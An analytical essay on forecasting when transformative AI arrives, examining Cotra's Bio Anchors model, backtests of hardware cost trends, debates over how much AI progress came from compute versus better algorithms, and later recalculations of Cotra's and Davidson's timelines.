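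The two calculations for 2006 support Yudkowsky's objection, since a later observer could credit either. The objection is weaker against forecasters such as Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, who each named a trend and a date decades ago, so nobody needs to guess which trend they would have chosen. But they chose different things to measure, and anyone who now picks the best of them is still choosing in hindsight.

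Cotra's framework is particularly hard to backtest because it accepts almost any inputs. A reviewer, in a post under *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the report, counts this as a strength. The reviewer thinks her model makes very few assumptions and compares it to a climate model rather than a line extended on a graph of temperatures. Someone who believes that AI is short of data rather than compute can still use it by entering a much higher requirement and a different rate of improvement. The reviewer is right that this makes the framework useful for organising a disagreement. But climate scientists can start a model with measurements from an earlier decade and compare the result with the weather that followed. Because Cotra's framework fits every view about the main obstacle to AI, only the numbers a particular person put into it can be scored, and Cotra described hers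 as "very much in flux."

### An anchor that moves

Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from the computation used by evolution to that used by a single brain, offers another way to apply the method to earlier years, with an anchor that moves as knowledge grows. He puts the researchers of 1960 at the evolution end. He supposes that, with an unlimited computer, their quickest route to AI would have been an enormous evolutionary contest between programs. On his account, gradient descent had by 2021 reduced the computation required by ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of one brain.

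Unlike a fixed anchor, this explains why each generation of forecasters picked a different number. The evolution estimate fairly described what people could have done with no understanding of minds, and Cotra's what they could do with gradient descent. In his review, Alexander took the lower end of the scale to be the computation in a human childhood, which makes sense because the speed needed to run a brain can't be compared directly with a total amount of computation.

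The evidence that the computing requirement has fallen consists of two rough estimates, and any date forecast from it depends heavily on when the first estimate stopped being the best available. If the requirement fell by ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020, it fell by one every six years. If that continues, and hardware costs halve every two and a half years, a $10 million budget will meet the requirement in 2051. But the count of evolution's operations dates from about 2006, and a forecaster could as reasonably say that the whole fall happened between then and 2020. The budget would then meet the requirement in 2031.

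Yudkowsky advises against this kind of calculation. He says some researchers may already know methods that others don't, and that big inventions tend to surprise people who try to predict when they will arrive. He also admits that the moving anchor is a "clever argument" meant to give people a slightly better answer while they go on making most of the same mistakes. To picture how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. If such a book could exist, AI could eventually need less computation than one brain uses.

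### Backtests of the hardware trend

Hardware costs are the only input with enough history for a statistical test. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the costs and production of sixty-two technologies, from chemicals to computer components. For each technology, they chose successive past dates, fitted a formula to the data up to each date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

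They tried six formulas, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936 and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially, so each doubling took about the same number of years. This is mostly good news for compute forecasters, since a simple trend over time did nearly as well as any other formula. But if production drives the fall in costs, the trend will change when production stops growing at its usual rate.

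Nagy and colleagues measured forecast errors on a logarithmic scale, where predicting double the true value counts the same as predicting half of it. The square root of the error typically rose by about 0.025 for each additional year, so the error itself grew faster the further ahead the forecast.

Farmer and François Lafond (2016) explained how such errors arise in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, which used fifty-three technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by an average amount each year plus or minus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version, a forecast made τ years ahead from m past yearly changes has an error with variance of about

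σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the sum of the shocks still to come. The second is there because the forecaster has only estimated the average rate, and an error in the rate adds up every year. In practice good years tend to follow good years, which makes the errors somewhat larger, and Farmer and Lafond corrected for this. When they made forecasts from past dates, the errors followed the distribution that their theory predicted.

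Suppose computing costs halve every eighteen months, a typical shock is about 25%, and the forecaster has twenty years of data. These are round numbers for illustration, and the correction is not applied.

| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | The same error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 2.6 | 2 |
| 20 | Factor of 5 | 3½ |
| 40 | Factor of 15 | 6 |

On these figures, Moravec's twenty-two-year forecast of a supercomputer was likely to be accurate to within several years, and it came true about six years early. He deserves credit for the forecast, but he did not need unusual luck. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was about four hundred times too high, far outside the typical error for a forecast made twenty years ahead. He had assumed that costs would fall at an accelerating rate, whereas the formula applies to forecasts that assume the average rate will continue.

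Farmer and Lafond's tests left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so the results apply only when a forecaster already knows that a technology is improving. The tests also forecast at most about twenty years ahead, so they don't support the dates 2120 and 2178 in the evolution column, which depend on a trend lasting well over a century.

A forecaster who accepts the formula still has to choose which years of data to use. Alexander reports that when Cotra wrote, the cost of computing had recently been halving only every three or four years. She assumed two and a half because she expected new chips to restore the older, faster trend. With no other improvement, a halving time of three and a half years would have put the run of 10³³ operations in 2125 instead of 2095.

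### Which inputs can be tested

Forecasts of the price of computing hold up in backtests over ten or twenty years, with errors that a forecaster can estimate in advance, but forecasts of budgets have no comparable record. Moravec changed his mind twice about who would pay for the machine, and he could not have used any formula from the history of technology to predict whether companies would one day spend billions of dollars on AI. Before the 2010s, there were hardly any measurements of how much better methods reduce the computing needed, so a tester who applies such a reduction to 1988 has to make up the number, as happened in the reconstruction of the 2050 claim.

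If computers exceed an estimate of the computation AI requires and still nobody can build AI, the estimate was too low for the methods of the day. Estimates of 10¹³ operations per second, 10²² operations in total, and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second have all failed this test. The $1 billion supercomputer Fugaku had passed the last of these by 2020. But past data cannot show that a higher estimate is correct, because until somebody builds AI there is no outcome to compare it with.

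Cotra, by contrast, said she had spent most of her time on the requirement, which came out as a distribution more than twenty orders of magnitude wide, and relatively little on prices, methods and spending, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Her choice is understandable, because most of the uncertainty lies in the requirement, but it meant that she worked least on the inputs that later data could most easily correct.

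## How much of AI progress came from computing power

Forecasters who use hardware trends to predict AI timelines assume that AI improves mainly because developers use more computation. If they are wrong, they could predict the price of computing perfectly and still learn little about AI. Carl Shulman defended the assumption in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He described AI progress as a function of compute, researchers' work and time. He said compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few. He wanted forecasters to use all three inputs but to give compute "pride of place," because it had changed the most.

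Vanessa Kosoy objected that growth in compute should not be compared with growth in labour. The number of researchers affects how fast methods improve, not how good they already are. If a hundred people work on AI for thirty years, labour has not grown, but they know far more at the end than at the start. Better methods could therefore have contributed a lot to progress even if labour grew slowly.

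Shulman answered that other evidence could separate the effects of hardware and software. He mentioned experiments that mix old and new hardware and software, sudden changes in the supply of compute, such as when researchers could first run general programs on graphics chips, and data on whether compute or labour better predicts the results of individual papers. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware drove more of the improvement, though software also contributed.

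### Methods that stop improving

Kosoy doubted this, because some old methods seem unable to match modern systems on any hardware. She asked about three of them. For the claim to hold, alpha-beta pruning, a classic way for game programs to search through moves while skipping sequences that cannot affect their choice, would have to match AlphaGo. Support vector machines, which sort examples into categories by finding the boundary that separates them most widely, would have to match the best image classifiers. Chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that used hand-written rules to turn a user's statements into questions, would have to compete with GPT-3.

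Mark Xu theorized that each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range, so extra compute might not let an old algorithm match a new one. He suggested that AlphaGo might be only about ten times as efficient as alpha-beta pruning within the older algorithm's range, though he admitted that he had made up this figure.

Xu's theory includes a rule for assigning credit. Suppose a new algorithm is three times as efficient as the old one when it appears, and keeps improving with a million times more compute, while the old one stalls. Xu would credit the algorithm with the factor of three and hardware with most of the later improvement. Somebody else could credit the algorithm with all the improvement, since the extra compute would have been useless without it. They would agree about what happened and disagree only about the credit. Yudkowsky also accepts that algorithms differ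 in this way. He says one could guess early on that support vector machines would never lead to human-level AI, because nobody could keep getting better answers by giving them more compute.

Xu's rule makes sense for a forecaster who expects somebody to find the next algorithm soon after the current one stalls, because the wait then depends mostly on hardware. If finding the next algorithm might take twenty years, the rule hides the main source of delay.

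### Chess in 1995 and 2015

Chess allows a direct comparison, because old programs still run on new computers and players have a common scale of strength, the Elo rating. Paul Christiano used measurements by a researcher called Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish, which contain a trained neural network, because he wanted to measure only the compute used while playing.

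Christiano concluded that someone with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Someone with modern hardware could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. Even if hardware had cut spending by a factor of only 1,000, it would account for three of the 4.7 orders of magnitude saved, or 64%. Christiano judged that hardware had been several times more important than software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

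He then pointed out that the ranking reverses if the question is how to reach the performance of 2015, and software looks far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

The reversal is easiest to see on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and playing strength on the vertical axis. The old program's curve rises and then flattens, because each further gain in its rating takes a larger multiple of compute. The new program's curve lies above it, and the horizontal distance between the curves shows how much less compute the new program needs to reach the same strength. At the strength of a 1995 champion, the old program needs 50 times as much compute as the new one. At the strength of a 2015 champion, the difference is far larger because the old curve is almost flat.

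Charlie Steiner, another commenter, wrote a toy formula for this. He supposed that the rating equals log(log(compute)) plus a term for software that rises steadily with time, and that compute grows exponentially, so log(compute) is simply t. The rating then improves at a rate of

1/t + 1

where the first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes twice as much as software when t is a half, the same when t is one, and a tenth as much when t is ten. Steiner left out all the constants, so his formula cannot date the crossover. But it shows how hardware can grow at a constant exponential rate, with no slowdown in chip-making, and still become the less important input.

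Either question about chess is reasonable. Christiano was interested in what would happen if one project suddenly gained twenty years of software progress over its rivals. He thought the factor of 50 was relevant to that, though he noted that a comparison with Deep Blue would give a much more extreme ratio. A forecaster of human-level AI has a different problem, because nobody has yet reached that level of performance. The forecaster is like someone in 1995 estimating the compute needed to play chess at the 2015 level by running Fritz on ever larger machines. That estimate would have been far too high, and the forecaster would have had to guess how much software improvements would lower it.

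### Two tests with old methods

Yudkowsky's challenge to play professional Go with the methods of 2006 was a similar test of Cotra's assumption that the compute required halves every two to three years. His other test was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 used the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. If Cotra's rate held for language, someone should have been able to match GPT-2 without the transformer or anything invented after 2017, using only about twice as much compute.

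Kokotajlo guessed that Open Philanthropy would call its rate an average, with faster progress on some tasks and slower progress on others. Cotra replied that the compute requirement in a given year meant the compute a team would buy under the best plan it could think of. The team would be about the size of AlphaGo's, start work that year, have two to five years, and be able to spend any amount of money on computers, data and low-skilled labour. She thought good researchers could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she was unsure of the ratios.

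A team on these terms could use part of its budget to invent better methods than those already published. If it started in 2006, it might discover how to train deep networks. This possibility makes Cotra's claim about Go more plausible than the claim Yudkowsky attacked. It also makes Cotra's claim almost impossible to check, because nobody can run the project and some of the compute it seems to require would actually go to research.

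### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) have since run something close to the GPT-2 test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on the same kind of text and compared how much compute each needed to predict it equally well. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard network for language before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. Neil Thompson, whose earlier studies Shulman had cited, supervised the work.

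"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tries to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its first experiments removed newer features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested features, the total reduction stayed below a factor of 100.

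Most of the missing efficiency appeared when they increased the compute. They defined the gain from a new method as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. In their experiments, the avoidable part of each network's prediction error fell as a power of compute, roughly a·C^(−α) for the LSTM and b·C^(−β) for the transformer, with β larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

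f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its exponent is larger. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. If α were 80% of β, the advantage would grow tenfold each time compute grew by a factor of 100,000. Jacob Cannell had similarly suggested in the 2021 discussion that the important advances tend to change the shape of the scaling curve.

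At 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. Yudkowsky was therefore right that twice GPT-2's compute would have been nowhere near enough. But if the trend holds, an LSTM could have reached a similar prediction error with perhaps a hundred times as much compute. Cotra's rate was wrong on this test, but her assumption that older methods would work with enough compute held up. Nobody has run such a test for Go or for Kosoy's three examples.

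Extrapolated to 2023, the advantage of an early transformer over an LSTM becomes 352-fold. The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between a larger model and more training text. A rule published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues allotted too little to text, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The mistake made little difference in small training runs, but at the scale of 2023 a developer who still followed the old rule would have needed about 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. All the other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360, or a little over twofold a year. The 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues think could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in their extrapolation.

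Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly the same period. If methods are credited with the full 22,000-fold gain, compute accounts for 62% of the combined improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. With the lower total of 3,360, its share is about two-thirds. But the two changes whose value grew with scale account for 88% of that lower total, also in orders of magnitude. Crediting those changes to compute as well, roughly in line with Xu's rule, raises its share to 96%. That figure overstates compute's share, because the transformer was already better than the LSTM with little compute.

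Ho described a serious limitation of the experiments in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the training runs they are meant to explain used about 100,000 times more. The trend might change somewhere between those scales, or look different with better-tuned LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. As a warning, they cite a simple training procedure that people long thought was much worse for transformers than a newer one, until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap.

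Ho nevertheless accepted much of the argument, even though it implied that his own estimate had been misleading. He and his colleagues had treated better methods as accumulating with time. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, explained the problem with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with size, Ho's procedure would record tenfold algorithmic progress over those years, even though nobody had invented a better method.

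The measured rate also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger modern transformers with mixture of experts, a later improvement that saves compute by using only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the yearly rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

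### What the yearly rates measure

Published estimates of the yearly gain disagree by much more than this. For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, Ho found estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Most of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
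|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3-fold | Core learning methods since 2018, leaving out the transformer itself |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Compute to reach the same prediction error, 2012 to 2023, measured from LSTMs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | The same, estimated from published models |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | About 4-fold | A developer's guess, probably including more efficient use of chips |
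| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold, probably 2 to 50 | All training compute to reach the same ability, including gains from better data |
| Lines through benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | The least training compute with which anyone has matched an earlier model |

The highest figures come from choosing a benchmark score, finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measuring how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across several scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. The results are erratic because few models qualify at each score, and Ho mentions one of 30,000-fold a year.

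It also measures how little compute developers need to catch up. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model called BERT using 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with benchmarks in mind. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute misses. The leading developers have no better model to copy, so a forecaster predicting when somebody will first build human-level AI cannot assume that these developers will save compute at the same rate.

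Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has far better information than outsiders, but Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate counts some hardware gains as software gains. Suppose a company buys more chips and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed instead of 60%. Engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. Their work yields a real 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips will count the same compute twice. Byrnes says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, so his account of what Amodei meant is a guess.

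Byrnes argues that most progress since 2018 came from outside the core learning method. Developers found ways to handle longer texts, fitted their software to particular chips, and bought or generated much better data. They also made changes that efficiency figures don't describe well, such as training models on human feedback. He thinks improvements to the core method, apart from the transformer, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

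Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. The last three figures are illustrative, since he chose them to be plausible and to multiply to the right total. The hardware figure is based on a measured trend, and it accounts for only 28% of the saving when measured in orders of magnitude.

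This is much less than its share in chess, although both comparisons measure progress in matching an old level of performance. The chess comparison covers about twenty years, during most of which chips improved quickly. The price of computing has recently fallen by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and developers have obtained most of their additional compute by spending more. The nanochat comparison excludes that increase in spending because Karpathy was trying to match GPT-2 cheaply, not to build the best model he could afford.

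Ho noticed that his guess of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with the experiments on learning methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. His rate would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both help explain the discrepancy, but he is not sure they are enough. He leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent period, because AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

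That observation counts against the view that larger training runs explain nearly all AI progress. But it does not show that compute in general had stopped mattering, since developers also use compute to generate data and try out ideas.

### When compute pays for the ideas

Shulman included such indirect effects in his original argument. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, refine the way a chess program scores positions, and adopt algorithms that work well only on large machines. Kosoy's distinction between hardware and algorithms is harder to maintain if hardware helped people find the algorithms.

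Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs and serving users. The correction of Kaplan's rule shows why experiments can need so much compute. Byrnes notes that the mistake in the rule made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

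Small experiments can mislead when a method's value depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only on a small budget might reasonably discard it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, so only someone with a large budget could discover that they work.

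When larger experiments help researchers find better methods, the shares of credit for compute and methods need not add up to 100%. Suppose training compute grows a thousandfold and better methods contribute a factor of a hundred, for a total gain of five orders of magnitude. A direct count gives compute three-fifths of the credit. But suppose also that researchers would have found only half of the methods, in orders of magnitude, without the larger experiments. Without the growth in compute, four of the five orders would have been lost, which suggests that compute deserves 80% of the credit. Without better methods, two would have been lost, which suggests 40% for methods. Each figure correctly measures how much progress depended on that factor, and together they add up to 120%.

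It is hard to tell from history how many methods researchers would have found with less compute, because labour has been growing too. By one outside estimate, OpenAI's staff has grown 2.3-fold a year since the start of 2023, while its compute for experiments has grown 3.7-fold. At these rates, Shulman's contrast between compute growing by many orders of magnitude and labour growing by a few is much weaker.

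The split between computing power and better methods matters to a forecaster mainly when growth in one of them changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Combined with their 2.1-fold annual gain from better methods, effective compute grows about 8.6-fold a year, which would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in a little over six years. If spending on compute then levelled off, a forecaster who treats the gain from methods as independent would expect the same gap to take about nineteen years. But most of that gain came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, so it would largely stop too, and the time needed to close the gap would depend on whether somebody found another idea as good.

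## The 2020 Bio Anchors report checked against six years of data

Cotra estimated each growth rate behind her forecast, and researchers have since measured most of them. She was fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is about 200%. Her median date was 2052. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the debate now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he argues that correcting the figure for methods would have brought her forecast very close. Simple arithmetic partly supports him, but a 2025 re-run of a similar model produced a date around 2030 only when the compute requirement was also changed.

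### How the model works

Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. A model that runs at a thousand times human speed therefore doesn't count as needing a thousand times the computation.

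She estimated P, the number of parameters, from existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter per input. She expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people talk and react. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose 3 × 10¹⁴, towards the low end, because developers would want a smaller model that needed less data.

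She considered any horizon length H from one second to several years plausible. In her example of an automated customer service agent, much of the training would go into producing sensible English, which gets feedback almost word by word. She guessed that models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine programming, research assistance and repetitive manual factory work. Language models now do a good deal of the first three, but the factory work has proved much harder to automate. She allowed for long horizons in case transformative AI needed abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting years.

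Cotra then gave each anchor a weight. These are the weights in the 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| None, because every anchor is too low | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the same weights in its summary, except that it swaps the figures for short and long horizons.

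The other half of the model estimates how much compute a developer could afford. One dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on a single training run to reach $1 billion by 2025. After that, the largest budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. She also expected better methods to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at two to five orders of magnitude.

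For each year, the model compares the affordable compute with the range of possible requirements. It gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Spending, prices and the length of training

In 2025, John Crox published a detailed check of a later version of the model, comparing its inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Alexander drew on it for his own comparison. The table combines their figures with Cotra's assumptions.

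| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training budget | $1 billion by 2025, then 1.4-fold growth a year | About 2.5-fold growth a year |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold a year |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Counted separately |
| Better methods | 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

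The $1 billion forecast seemed extravagant in 2020, when the most expensive training run had cost a few million dollars at most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. If that estimate is right, Cotra's forecast was two and a half times too high.

A group with more recent information did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about several of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023.

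Cotra's forecast that budgets would grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025 is still open to question. They had been growing much faster, but Crox doubted that this could continue beyond about 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Cotra got the rate of hardware improvement about right but started from too high a price. Her 2020 figures work out to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. In 2022 she raised this nearly tenfold, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used, and developers were using more of their chips' theoretical speed. According to Hadshar, even the revised forecast was out of date by 2023. A tenfold error in the starting price matters less than it sounds, because effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year makes up for it in under two years.

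Cotra also left out the length of training runs. A company that trains a model for four months instead of two gets twice the compute from the same chips. Alexander thinks this was a reasonable simplification at the time.

### One study of image recognition

The estimate for better methods rested mainly on one study. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it performed as well as AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom. The compute needed to reach that level halved about every sixteen months. They also reported that, on fixed hardware, the running time of software for a standard type of optimisation problem had halved every thirteen months over two decades.

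In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra says she had done "very little research" on the subject and spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She knew of an earlier study by Katja Grace covering six fields but did not examine it in detail. Christiano, who knew Grace's results, thought they implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be easier on a narrow problem like image recognition than on a transformative model, which might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure the other way.

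Later research supported those readers. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one, where many remain. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest another reason, since the most valuable new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

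In a discussion under his Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander says that Cotra's forecast would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate of improvement upwards. Whether he is right depends on the size of the adjustment. Cotra nearly doubled the halving time, from sixteen months to about thirty. If she had nearly halved it instead, to eight and a half months, methods would have improved about 2.7-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's threefold.

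Alexander was answering a commenter who suspected that social pressure had influenced the result. If Cotra had used a higher rate of improvement in methods, the commenter thought, she might have changed another input to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed and her other inputs were roughly correct. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040 through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in that rate. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date in several ways, but it isn't evidence that she was aiming for a particular one.

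### From growth rates to years

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, so Alexander's gap of twelve orders of magnitude puts the requirement near 10³⁵. At a constant growth rate the waits are

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

Starting from 2020, Cotra's rate gives about 2042 and the measured rate gives about 2032.

Cotra's published median was a decade later than 2042 because growth slows in her model. After 2025, budgets grow 1.4-fold a year, compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold and methods improve about 1.3-fold, for a combined growth of about 2.4-fold a year. In the early 2040s the largest budget reaches 1% of GDP and then grows only as fast as the economy, which she put at 3% a year. Limits on how far prices can fall and methods can improve slow growth further. She also reserved a 10% probability that the compute required is above all her anchors, so the overall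 chance reaches 50% only when the anchors together give about 56%.

The slowdown also helps explain why Crox and Alexander start from different growth rates. Crox was checking a model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, and puts its original growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold a year. He calculated this from the settings in Davidson's interactive model, where training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and methods improve about 1.25-fold. Alexander gives 3.6-fold for both Cotra and Davidson. If prices and methods each contribute 1.3-fold, that total requires budgets to grow about 2.1-fold a year, much faster than Cotra expected after 2025, so Alexander's figure probably includes some of the rapid growth she expected before then.

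The measured rates differ less. Alexander uses 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and Crox uses at least fourfold, and both multiply by three to account for better methods. The next table applies each set of figures to the same gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

| Correction | Wait on Alexander's figures | Wait on Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 years | 30 years |
| Physical compute only | 18 years | 17 years |
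| Methods only | 13 years | 15 years |
| Both | 11.7 years | 11 years |

On Alexander's figures, correcting methods alone removes nearly nine of the ten excess years, as he claims. On Crox's figures, it removes fifteen of nineteen, but correcting physical compute alone removes thirteen. Whichever correction is applied second appears small because the first has already made growth fast. Methods were the larger error on both sets of figures, but the error in physical compute looks minor only on Alexander's.

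The division also leaves out Cotra's limits on progress. She assumed that better methods could reduce the requirement for her medium-horizon network by at most three orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³¹. If methods improved threefold a year, developers would reach that limit in a little over six years. Even if they had reached it immediately, 3 × 10³¹ FLOP would not have become affordable until about 2043 under her assumptions about budgets and prices. To get a date near 2030 for this anchor, which she weighted most heavily, someone would have to raise the limit on methods as well as the rate, or change another input.

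### Davidson's model, run again

Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. As AI systems become able to do more AI research, they speed up the development of their successors. Investment also rises once people see how valuable the technology could be. Davidson wanted to predict when AI could do every task people were paid to do in 2020. Alexander says adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox describes the original model as predicting full automation around 2040.

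Crox first replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's, which moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. He then replaced the compute requirement.

Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2022. Crox instead began with what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had judged that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude more compute. From these figures Crox calculated that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson had assumed.

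| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox also worked out three scenarios with different assumptions about current automation and future growth. Full automation arrives between 2026 and 2035 in these scenarios, and he gives 2030 as the mean.

Alexander writes that Crox got 2030 by recalculating the model with Epoch AI's numbers, but he doesn't mention that Crox also used a lower requirement. The new growth rates alone gave late 2034. Crox changed the rates for physical compute and methods together, so correcting methods alone would presumably have given a date between late 2034 and 2040. That falls within the range Alexander reports for the current debate, so he can fairly say that the correction greatly improves the forecast. But the correction alone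 doesn't produce the 2030 date he uses to show how well the corrected model works.

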